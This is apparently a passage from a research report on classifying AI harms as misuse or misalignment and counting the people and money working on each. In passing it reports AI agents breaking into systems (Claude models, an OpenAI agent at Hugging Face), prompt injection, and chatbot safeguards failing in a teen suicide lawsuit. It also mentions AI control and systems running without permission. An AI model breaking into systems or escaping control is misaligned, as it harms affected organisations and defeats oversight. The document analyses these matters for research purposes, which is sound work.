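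### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and that the product was defective. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and argued in a court filing that the harm came at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

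OpenAI pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued the teenager had disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer replied that the teenager had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

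In this defence, "misuse" means use that the company did not permit, and the label helps the company by moving responsibility to the user. Funders usually mean something very different by the word. The working definition could be read to cover this case too, because it refers to harm that a user intends without saying who suffers it. It should be limited to harm to other people, so that it doesn't put a teenager in crisis in the same class as a fraudster.

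If the chatbot did what the family alleges, OpenAI's stated intentions support calling the harm misalignment. The company says it meant ChatGPT to direct people in danger to sources of help. It had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safety training could weaken over a long conversation (News, *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man*, 2025). If the family's lawyer is right that the chatbot behaved as programmed, it wasn't misaligned with its developer, and the fault lay in the design. Either way, OpenAI would bear more of the responsibility than if the harm were classed as misuse.

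Allmendinger and colleagues avoid the legal question. They have coders compare the use that led to the harm with the system's evident purpose. If the use fits that purpose, harm from the system's errors or design doesn't count as misuse. They also tell coders not to judge whether a misuse was foreseeable. A coder who considers personal conversation an ordinary use of a chatbot would not record misuse here.

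Plaintiffs can also blame the product when the user clearly meant to hurt others. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT either failed to recognise the threat or was never properly designed to do so. A shooting planned with a chatbot's help is plainly misuse under the outcome test, but a court may still have to decide whether the product was defective.

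### When the misuser owns the system

Guest and colleagues describe a "bad principal" problem, in which the head of a company or state misuses AI. This danger is quite different from misuse by a terrorist, a weak actor who gains the power to do harm that others can't easily defend against. The head of a company or state is already powerful and gains far more power over everyone else, perhaps enough to seize total control and keep it through constant surveillance.

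Both of these are misuse under the outcome test, but the other tests separate them. The terrorist is an adversary whom the developer wants to stop. The head of the company is allowed to use the system, and so is a government that has lawfully taken it over. Lin and colleagues count malicious insiders among the adversaries that security protects against. This covers an employee who steals a model, but not an owner who gives orders to their own system, because the owner isn't attacking it.

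Under the intention test, if a developer's chief executive orders a model to help with a coup and the model refuses, the model is misaligned. One way to avoid this uncomfortable result is to identify the developer with the company's published rules instead of whoever is giving the orders. Another is to count the public's wishes, but then someone has to say what the public wants.

Using the word "misuse" for both terrorism and seizures of power benefits anyone who works on terrorism. A team that trains models to refuse terrorists can say it works on misuse, and a funder may conclude that someone is dealing with seizures of power. Refusals may also help a little with seizures of power, if the company requires several people to approve access to any version of the model that doesn't refuse. These measures would do very little to stop a government from using AI to watch dissidents, which many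 governments would regard as routine.

### The results side by side

| Case | Who wanted the harm? | Whose wishes did the system go against? | Was there an adversary? | Did the system know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's business AI | The AI systems did and Bob accepted it: both | Only the public's: neither, by the working definition | No: system failure | Grace doesn't specify |
| Prompt injection | The attacker: misuse | The user's and the developer's: misalignment | Yes: misuse | Usually not: mistake |
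| Claude's break-ins | Nobody: accident | Anthropic's: misalignment | No: system failure | Varies by model, and partly unclear |
| Raine lawsuit | In dispute | OpenAI's, if safeguards failed; nobody's, if it behaved as designed | Nobody sought to harm others: system failure, if the allegations are true | Unclear |
| Lawful owner seizes power | The owner: misuse | The public's: neither, by the working definition | No outside attacker | The owner wants the act, so the test doesn't apply |

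None of the tests in the table gives a usable answer for every case, so an analyst has to choose which test comes first. A sensible rule is to ask first whether a person sought the harm or accepted it as a direct result of their own use. If so, and the harm was to someone else, the case counts as misuse, even if the system also went against its developer. This covers fraud, prompt injection and the lawful owner, though the lawful owner should be listed separately because stopping one takes different work.

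A harm that nobody sought counts as misalignment if the system went against its developer or legitimate user. Claude's break-ins belong there, and so does the Raine case if the safeguards failed. Bob's systems serve their users as intended and Bob adds almost nothing to the eventual harm, so that case fits better with the systemic risks that Grey and Segerie describe. Another analyst could reasonably put prompt injection under misalignment, arguing that a well-aligned assistant would know whom to obey. Either choice works if the analyst states the rule and uses it throughout.

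### Do classifiers agree?

A rule is only useful if different people get the same answer from it. There is little evidence on whether people agree when they judge intent, and there doesn't seem to be a published agreement figure for intent alone.

The closest thing to a test for distinguishing misuse from misalignment is the scheme that the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses to classify the causes of AI risks. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the scheme records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. An intentional act by a human would roughly be misuse, and an intentional act by an AI would be misalignment in Grace's sense. Mylius built a tool that uses a language model to apply the scheme to reports in the public AI Incident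 Database.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared language models' classifications of AI incidents with people's. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. On causes, all eight models tested agreed with the final labels clearly more often than the reviewers had initially agreed with each other. The reviewers must therefore have disagreed about some causes at first, but the comparison combines responsibility, intent and timing, so it doesn't show how often they disagreed about intent.

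The reviewers' agreement was 0.56 on the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act and only 0.31 on the severity of the harm, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for much confidence in any of these numbers.

Causes may be harder to classify than effects. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, measured how well coders agreed on a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing them. Their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed.

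Allmendinger and colleagues got much better results. On 100 incidents, agreement between an AI coder and a human was 0.92 across all labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between two AI coders on the type of risk was 0.88 to 0.90. Clear rules for close calls probably helped. Under the first rule, deliberate harm by a person belongs under malicious use, while a system that misbehaves by itself belongs under misinformation or system safety.

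High agreement doesn't make the rule a good one. The rules class a fake video as malicious use if a campaign or a known political group made it, but as misinformation if it is a single fake that spreads without anyone identifying its maker. The intention may have been the same in both cases, so the label depends on whether a reporter identified the maker. Both AI coders were also Claude models, so they may agree partly because of habits that a different coder would not share.

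An analyst's choice of incidents can matter more than how well the coders agree. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents, and system safety 13%. Among the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to a company's filings with the American securities regulator, malicious use fell to 8% and system safety rose to 30%. The shares changed mainly because many reports of malicious use don't name a company that made or deployed the AI. An analyst estimating scale would conclude that malicious use was over three times as common as system safety incidents from the full set, but only about a quarter as common from the matched set.

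Neither share measures misalignment in the sense that worries 80,000 Hours. The system safety category includes an accident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 Amazon workers in hospital. The accident meets the working definition because the robot did something its owner didn't intend, but few people who fund alignment research have accidents like this in mind.

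Other projects allow more than one classification per incident. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues let their two coders record every cause that applied to each of 499 incidents, so one incident could count as both malicious use and a failure of the system's safeguards. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues think this can be useful because the schemes help answer different questions, but they note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

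When comparing neglectedness, it makes sense to record the answers to the four tests separately and apply the priority rule afterwards. Someone who prefers another rule can then re-sort the same harms without rereading every report. If a harm gets both labels, the analyst can include it in the scale of each category when comparing them, but must count it only once when adding them together.

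## Counting the people and money behind alignment

After sorting the harms, an analyst needs a figure for R, the resources already going to each category. For misalignment, a good place to start is headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 FTEs were working on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. (An FTE, or full-time equivalent, is one person's full-time work or the same amount spread over several people.) The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

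The total of 1,100 counts people working on AI safety, which is a wider field than misalignment. Under a strict boundary, fewer than a fifth of them clearly work on misalignment.

### How the count works

McAleese listed organisations and estimated the FTEs at each from its team page, LinkedIn, its publications and the people associated with them. The final number for each was "an intuitive guess". This method works for a university group with nine people on its website, but is much harder to apply to a large company where only some of the staff work on safety. For the companies, McAleese looked at research agendas and publications, and tried to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The estimates were 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

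One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese accepted that the figures could be too low and that the method misses employees who work on safety only some of the time. The four companies make up 90 of the 604 technical FTEs at active organisations. If their true number were twice that, the technical total would rise by about 15%.

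The count may also miss people elsewhere. A third reader noticed that the estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 technical researchers in the 2022 edition to over 100 in the new one. Perhaps each edition includes people the previous one missed, in which case the 2025 figure could be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that the new edition does include more organisations, which supports this explanation. But the new edition also assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This assumption inflates the estimates for past years, which isn't evidence that the 2025 figure is too low. It also means the post's growth rate for technical FTEs, 21% a year, is probably too low.

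The post's totals don't quite match. The text gives 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs, 604 of them at organisations that are still active. The table has 69 rows that add up to 629, but its printed total is 645. McAleese promised to delete a duplicate row, so the printed total may be left over from an earlier version. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, and the table gives 45 and 489. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

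### The technical total under four boundaries

McAleese gives each organisation a single category, and no category is simply called alignment. Interpretability has 122 FTEs. Nine smaller categories also seem to belong in a narrow count, because they aim to make AI systems act as intended or to contain systems that don't:

- safety in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward (29)
- AI control, which tries to prevent damage even from a misaligned model (11)
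- alignment of several AI systems that interact (11)
- agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals (8)
- theoretical safety research (4)
- monitoring of models' written reasoning (4)
- value learning (3)
- provably safe AI (1)
- safety of brain-like AI (1)

These add up to 72, so the narrow count is 122 + 72 = 194. The table below starts with this count and widens the boundary, leaving out the three organisations that have closed.

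| Boundary | FTEs added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability only | 122 + 72 | 194 |
| Plus evaluations | 100 | 294 |
| Plus AI security and general safety of large language models | 21 + 82 | 397 |
| Plus everything else on the list | 190 + 17 | 604 |

If scale and tractability stay the same, using the largest total (604) instead of the smallest (194) cuts the estimated value of the next researcher to about a third, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

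The biggest problem is the last row, a miscellaneous category of 190 people, mostly for experimental research that covers several topics. It includes all 30 people at Google DeepMind, so the narrow count leaves out the whole company, even though McAleese mentions its interpretability team as an example of the work that qualifies. Adding the entire category would raise the narrow count to 384, but that is too high because the category also contains MATS (20), which trains new researchers, and Constellation (18), which gives them somewhere to work. The true narrow figure is probably between 194 and 384, a range almost as wide as the gap between the first and third boundaries.

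Other rows are ambiguous because each organisation can have only one label. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, though the company also does other safety research. Moving them to the general category for language models would reduce the narrow count to 154. That general category includes MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group (10 people), whose name suggests it belongs under alignment.

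Evaluations are ambiguous for a different reason. Guest and colleagues describe them as tests of whether a system has dangerous capabilities, a tendency to use them for harm, or both. A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus mainly concerns misuse, while a test of whether it deceives its developer concerns misalignment. Half of the 100 evaluation FTEs are at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that runs both kinds. Splitting the 100 evenly would lower the count for the second boundary from 294 to 244. Research on jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into breaking its rules, is similarly hard to classify and appears in several categories.

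The non-technical table is no easier to sort, because labels such as "governance" and "advocacy" don't indicate which risk anyone works on. Its largest entries are the European AI Office (50 people) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40). A law that makes companies test their models could reduce both misuse and misalignment. An analyst who counts all 489 people as working on misalignment should have a reason for not counting them as working on misuse too.

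### 80,000 Hours' two headcounts

Besides its figure of around 1,000 people on alignment and control, 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can compete with people at almost all mental work.

The second number is larger partly because it covers more risks. Besides loss of control, 80,000 Hours worries that small groups could gain unprecedented power, weapons could become easier to obtain, AI systems might have welfare of their own, and all this could lead to war. The first two are largely misuse under the working definition. A misalignment headcount of "a few thousand" therefore includes some people who work on misuse.

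It probably covers more organisations too. 80,000 Hours thinks the count of 1,100 might be too low because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. That isn't quite accurate, since McAleese includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study AI's effects on society more broadly. But many relevant people work in places that wouldn't be on any list of AI safety organisations, such as ordinary university departments.

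The figure of 1,000 is harder to explain. It is close to McAleese's total for the whole field, but almost half of that total is policy work. If it counts only technical researchers, it is about two-thirds higher than the total in the technical table and five times the narrow count. It could still be right if the table misses as many people as the third reader suspected. Or 80,000 Hours may be using "alignment and control" loosely to mean the whole field, in which case the number is reasonable but mislabeled. Misalignment looks considerably more neglected if the figure covers the whole field than if it counts only technical researchers.

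80,000 Hours shows how small the alignment field is by comparing its few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations. This compares specialists in one field with an employer's entire staff. A reader of McAleese's post made a similar comparison with jobs in climate change, and someone objected that the government's definition of "green jobs" includes many that aren't research. A comparison of alignment with misuse can go wrong in the same way if it counts only researchers on one side and everyone with a related job on the other.

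In a May 2026 comment on a post about the shortage of grantmakers, Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated the 2025 count to about 1,400 FTEs. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) replied that this was probably too low, because the 2025 figures had undercounted company staff and missed academics. There is slight support for this in an earlier extrapolation that also proved too low. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 2025 count.

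### What the funding totals add together

Abramovitch was commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient. Muehlhauser expected Coefficient to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main funding partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from the grants platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November, lists Coefficient and 12 other funders. Their figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Some of this money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants.

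The 2026 figure is a forecast, and these forecasts can change a lot within months. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, would move $350 million in 2026. That estimate came from doubling the growth in a total on Longview's website over the first half of the year. By November the estimate was $200 million, based on a hiring page that Longview had since removed.

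Much of the money isn't for alignment. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, accounts for $100 million of the 2026 total. Within AI safety, it is interested in preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The $100 million also seems to include its other causes, such as animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million includes biosecurity and cybersecurity. Without these two funders, the 2026 total falls by about a fifth, to $1.5 billion.

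That is still not a total for alignment, because Coefficient's grants are mixed too. Manifund reports that Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (attracting and training people). The security work may be aimed at thieves and spies as much as at misaligned models. Some technical research also covers both misuse and misalignment. In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 areas of technical safety research it wanted to fund, and one of its favourites combined jailbreaks with unintentional misalignment.

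The Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is easier to classify. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The last two also have their own rows in Manifund's table, and nobody has published how much each backer gave, so adding the £27 million to the table may count part of it twice. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be a large sum.

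The lowest estimate comes from *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), which describes a model of future donations that starts from $0.22 billion of "strict" AI safety funding in 2025. That is well under half of Manifund's total for the same year. The word "strict" suggests a narrower boundary, but the post doesn't define it, so it's unclear whether the difference went to governance, security, training programmes or something else.

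### A critic's total

People who think the field has too much money have also tallied its funding. Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps what critics call the "AI doom" ecosystem, had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of philanthropists. They include Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin and FTX's convicted founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used this research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

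Weiss-Blatt's total adds up several donors' gifts over multiple years, while R in the formula is a yearly amount. For example, according to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, has organized about $216 million in gifts and grants since 2019, but only $35 million of that was in 2025. Using the $216 million for R instead of the $35 million would make the next dollar look about one-sixth as valuable.

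The total also covers more than alignment research. It includes all efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI, which can come from misuse too. Many of the groups Weiss-Blatt documents campaign for strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI.

The total is still plausible. If Manifund's forecast is right, the funders in its table will give about $2.4 billion in 2025 and 2026 combined, before removing the double counting. A critic could therefore use the field's own numbers to reach a cumulative figure of more than $2 billion by the end of 2026.

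| Total | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $0.22 billion (PierreChuzeville) | 2025 | "Strict" AI safety, undefined |
| $0.35 billion (Coefficient, reported by Manifund) | 2025 | One funder's technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| $0.57 billion (sum of Manifund's figures) | 2025 | Listed funders' AI safety grants, with some double counting |
| $1.85 billion (sum of Manifund's figures) | 2026, expected | The same, with several new funders |
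| Over $1 billion (Weiss-Blatt, reported by Fortune) | Several years, to 2025 | A circle of donors' giving on existential risk from AI |

People who want more donations have a reason to prefer the figures at the top of this table, and people who want to show that the field has too much influence, those at the bottom. A cumulative total that includes advocacy is a fair measure of political influence, but judging neglectedness requires a yearly figure that covers the same risk as the estimate of scale. The table contains no such figure for misalignment. The closest is probably the $0.22 billion, if "strict" means what it seems to.

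### When money and people disagree

Dividing the money by the people gives a rough check on both. The $566 million for 2025 is over $500,000 for each of the 1,100 FTEs, some of whom work for companies or governments and don't need grants. Salaries alone are unlikely to account for this. Some grants cover several years, such as the $25.6 million that Coefficient awarded BlueDot in 2025 for the following three, and others pay for computing, events or training. But a figure this high is also roughly what we would expect if the headcount had missed a lot of people.

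Funders may not yet have spent the money they have set aside. Muehlhauser argues that Coefficient has too few staff to find and check good projects, so hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to believe and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser didn't discuss those five, but replied that an organisation might do some good with more money and still fall short of the return Coefficient requires.

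PierreChuzeville models a much more extreme shortage. In the main scenario, money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders raises the funding available for strict AI safety to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of it. The exact figures don't mean much because they depend on guesses about share prices and what the founders will do with their wealth. But the direction is plausible, and it implies that an extra dollar could be worth very little in a field where an extra experienced researcher or grantmaker was worth a great deal. Comparing misuse and misalignment separately in dollars and in FTEs is therefore better than converting everything into dollars.

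### Whether product training counts

AI companies put a lot of work into making their products follow instructions. Under the working definition, a model that ignores a legitimate user's instructions is misaligned, so this work reduces misalignment. McAleese's rule excludes most of the people who do it because they don't work full-time on safety. Including them could make the headcount many times larger.

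The best argument for leaving them out is that their work isn't neglected. Guest and colleagues expect companies to pay for more useful products but to spend too little on reducing large-scale risks. A company in a race wants to spend on whatever puts it ahead. It can easily tell from users' reactions and standard tests when a model has become more useful, but it can't easily tell when a catastrophe has become less likely. It may also keep much of the profit from a powerful system while bearing only part of the cost of a disaster, although Guest and colleagues have not tried to measure that part.

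Unfortunately, the same technique often does both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones those people prefer. Guest and colleagues point out that researchers have used this both to improve models' summaries of text and to make models decline harmful requests. Another example is a method in which AI systems debate each other. Its inventors proposed it as a way to teach AI complex human goals, but also described how it could make image classification more accurate.

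An analyst therefore can't sort this work by technique, and its stated purpose isn't a reliable guide either. Guest and colleagues warn that researchers who want to make AI more capable may describe their work as alignment to get funding. Others may honestly disagree about what a project mainly achieves. A funding total based on grant titles could therefore include a lot of product development.

Guest and colleagues suggest that public funders should favour projects with a high ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. Their examples include stopping AI systems from seeking more power than they need, detecting when a system starts behaving in a new way, and building misaligned models to study them. They acknowledge that some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with these choices. They note that as public spending grows, the projects with the best ratios will run out, and funders may have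 to move on to work that companies have more reason to do themselves.

Someone counting people can similarly weight them by how much they contribute to reducing serious misalignment. Suppose companies employ 1,000 people (an invented number) to train products to follow instructions. Counting them all in full raises the narrow headcount from 194 to 1,194, which makes the next researcher look about a sixth as valuable. If each contributes only a twentieth as much as a dedicated researcher, they count as 50 full-time equivalents and the total is 244. The twentieth is a guess, but stating it lets critics substitute their own estimate and recalculate the total.

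The weight given to people who fix chatbots that ignore instructions should depend on which harms the analyst included in scale. If scale includes the harm those chatbots cause, these people should count in full. If it includes only harm from systems capable enough to hide their goals and take control, most of these people are working on a different problem and should count for little, unless ordinary product training also prevents hidden goals. Whether it does is one of the main disagreements among alignment researchers.

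## Counting cybersecurity, biosecurity and content moderation as work on misuse

Most people who work on alignment would describe their work that way. Work on misuse is harder to count, because many of the people who reduce misuse have never thought about AI risk. A bank's fraud investigator, a scientist who tests sewage for new viruses and a moderator who deletes fake nude pictures all make it a bit harder to do harm with AI. Current spending on reducing misuse is tens of millions of dollars a year or hundreds of billions, depending on how many such people an analyst includes.

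### Three tests for general protective work

An analyst can narrow the count by asking whether the work would happen without AI. Banks investigated fraud long before chatbots existed, so their investigators fail this test. Software that blocks prompt injection passes, because prompt injection wouldn't exist without AI. The test is easy to apply, but it doesn't show whether the work helps. Sewage monitoring fails the test, yet it would detect a virus designed with AI as readily as a natural one. An analyst who leaves this monitoring out of R has to lower tractability to account for it, as with ageing research.

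It also matters whether the work reduces the harm being ranked. A stockpile of good masks could save millions of lives in an engineered pandemic, and moderators who remove scam advertisements reduce fraud, but neither helps with the other problem. Two people who have read the same budgets can therefore disagree about whether misuse is neglected because one is thinking of catastrophes and the other of everyday abuse.

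The last test is whether a dollar would do about as much good if it were moved from the general work to AI-specific work. If so, the analyst can add the two budgets together. If the dollar would do ten times as much good after the move, a general dollar should count as about ten cents of AI-specific spending. "Good" has to mean a reduction in the harm being ranked, since a hospital's security budget also protects patients from threats unrelated to AI.

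This test is the most useful of the three and the hardest to apply. It requires a rough estimate of the value of the next dollar, which is what the whole calculation is supposed to find out. It can also mislead when a general field is crowded. The last dollar a hospital spends on firewalls may achieve very little, even though the firewalls as a whole stop many attacks. An analyst who values the entire budget at the rate of its last dollar will underestimate the existing effort.

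Few budgets pass or fail completely, so the sensible approach is to discount them, which means counting only the share that passes:

counted resources = budget × share that addresses the harm × value per dollar relative to dedicated work

Suppose a group of hospitals spends $10 million a year on computer security (all the numbers here are invented). A fifth of that goes toward defending against attacks in which AI makes a real difference, and each of those dollars is half as effective against them as a dollar spent on AI-specific safeguards. The analyst should count $1 million as spending on AI misuse. Both fractions are guesses, but counting none or all of the budget is also a guess, that the right share is zero or one.

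### Cybersecurity

The research firm Gartner forecasts that the world will spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner's 12.7% forecast*. Gartner's estimate has been fairly stable: a year earlier, its *Forecast: Information Security* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) gave a figure of $244 billion for 2026. But firms define the market differently, and the forecasts for 2027 from Gartner and its rival IDC differ by $86 billion.

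That gap is about 18 times as large as the entire AI-specific market. Gartner (2026) expects organisations to spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is a little over 1% of all security spending, and it divides as follows:

| Segment | 2026 spending, $ million |
|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 |
| AI usage control | 433 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 |
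| AI gateways | 251 |
| Other | 1,368 |

Only part of the $2.8 billion should count as spending against misuse. These products protect an organisation's own AI systems and help it follow regulations. Some of that clearly counts. Gartner predicts that by 2029 over half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls or prompt injection, and a prompt injection is misuse under the rule that puts a person's deliberate harm first. But a company that buys a governance platform to satisfy a regulator may not be preventing any misuse, and nearly half of the money is listed as "other". The total also seems to leave out defences against criminals who use AI to attack ordinary computers, which is the kind of misuse many people would think of first.

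An analyst could report a much larger figure by counting all spending on AI-enhanced security products and services as "AI security". Gartner expects these to make up 20% of security spending in 2026 and 57% in 2030, when it expects the total to reach $372.8 billion. That would put "AI security" at about $50 billion in 2026 and $212 billion in 2030. Much of that growth could come from vendors adding AI to products they already sell.

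Counting only the growth in cybersecurity spending, which is 12.7% or roughly $28 billion in 2026, would also overstate the response to AI-enabled attackers. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner attributes part of the growth in firewall sales to new AI data centres that need firewalls, and to vendors raising prices because memory chips cost more.

How much of the $247.5 billion an analyst should count depends mainly on the harm being assessed. For everyday abuse, a fairly large share should count, because the same defences stop an intruder whether or not AI wrote the malicious code. For catastrophes, very little should. 80,000 Hours considers AI-enabled cyberattacks unlikely to threaten humanity's existence on their own, but worries that they could give attackers access to something worse, such as a nuclear arsenal or the information needed to make a bioweapon. Security spending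 therefore counts if it protects a laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens, but hardly counts if it protects an ordinary retailer. The analyst should count about $2.5 billion if 1% of security spending is relevant to catastrophes, or about $250 million if 0.1% is, but nobody seems to have good evidence for choosing between these percentages.

### Neglected problems in a crowded field

A large total can also hide problems that almost nobody works on. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* (January 2026), Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving names five:

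- stopping thieves from copying or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- controlling who may use dangerous capabilities
- verifying what people are using AI chips for
- getting useful work safely out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy
- preventing, detecting and responding to AI systems that run without permission

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on these problems with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time workers. Even at $500,000 a year each, 50 full-time workers would cost $25 million, or one ten-thousandth of the world's security spending.

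The estimate is rough. Chaver, who calls the investigation relatively shallow, listed organisations and guessed how many people at each had contributed. The estimate probably misses unpublished work, which matters a lot because AI companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect their models. Chaver also works for a funder that wants more people to apply for grants in this area. But even if the true number were ten times higher, it would still be tiny compared with the rest of the field.

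A $247.5 billion industry has not yet dealt with problems like these, partly because customers pay for protection against the attacks they expect. Chaver notes a large gap between current market demand and the security that AI companies might need against the most capable states. A start-up that sells what customers want today may therefore never develop that protection. Another reason is that the organisations proposing solutions often don't build them. Policy researchers might describe how to secure a model's weights, but few engineering teams outside the AI companies can turn the proposal into something a data centre can install.

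The test of moving a dollar works well here. Chaver thinks the shortlist most needs experienced security engineers, including people from large cloud companies and national security. If one of them moved from protecting an ordinary cloud service to protecting model weights, the same skills would probably do much more to prevent a catastrophe. The ordinary security budget should therefore be discounted heavily, even though the staff it pays for could do the neglected work.

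The shortlist covers both misuse and misalignment. Protecting weights from theft and controlling who may use a dangerous capability are mainly about human attackers, while the items on untrustworthy AI workers and systems that run without permission are mainly about misalignment. An analyst who counts all 40 to 60 FTEs as work on misuse will overstate the size of that field, which is very small even at that count.

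Stronger security can make some kinds of misuse worse, and Chaver lists concentration of power among the risks it might increase. If only one company can run the most capable model and nobody can steal it, terrorists can't get it, but neither can anyone who might balance the power of the company's owner. Work to protect model weights should therefore be added to a count that covers terrorism, and possibly subtracted from one that covers seizures of power.

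Chaver considered securing critical infrastructure important but relatively well resourced, with an estimated 150 to 200 contributors, and correctly expected the response to AI-enabled attacks to get more money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a programme for water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and others, which starts in the United States and will expand to partner countries. Adding the $1 billion to a misuse total would make misuse look much less neglected, even though the programme does little for the five problems on the shortlist.

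It isn't obvious that the $1 billion should count in full, either. OpenAI is offering subsidised access to its own tools, along with training and technical support. The announcement gives no period, so we can't convert the amount into the yearly figure that R requires. Providing the access may cost OpenAI much less than the list price, and some recipients could become paying customers. A water company that gets a free security check is still safer, so the right figure is more than zero. But it should reflect what the recipients would have paid for the same protection, or what the protection achieves, rather than the list price.

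The programme passes the test of whether it would exist without AI, since OpenAI presents it as a response to AI-enabled attacks. But such attacks can come from AI agents as well as criminals. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's own agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A utility that gets better at keeping out intruders is also better protected against such agents.

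### Biosecurity

Biosecurity provides the clearest published example of discounting. 80,000 Hours starts with the roughly $130 billion the world spent on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks in 2024, most of it paid by governments. Much of the money goes on things that wouldn't help against a new engineered virus, such as vaccines for known diseases or preparations for anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. Greg Lewis, a biosecurity expert, weighted the spending by its relevance to catastrophic risks and arrived at $1 billion to $10 billion, or about 1% to 8% of the total. 80,000 Hours thinks the work that seems most effective in the worst cases probably gets less than $100 million.

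The same budget can therefore be counted as $130 billion, $10 billion, $1 billion or $0.1 billion, depending on how strict the test is for whether spending reduces the harm. The smallest figure might include, for example, research on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. 80,000 Hours considers this research some of the biggest recent progress on existential risks from pandemics, and says it was very different from conventional biosecurity.

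80,000 Hours also reports $1 billion of philanthropic funding for pandemic prevention. This overlaps with the $130 billion, and some of it may be no more useful against an engineered virus than the government money is. Because the figure is defined by who paid rather than by what the money does, it can't replace a weighted total. A philanthropist might still want to know it, because other donors are more likely than governments to react to a new grant.

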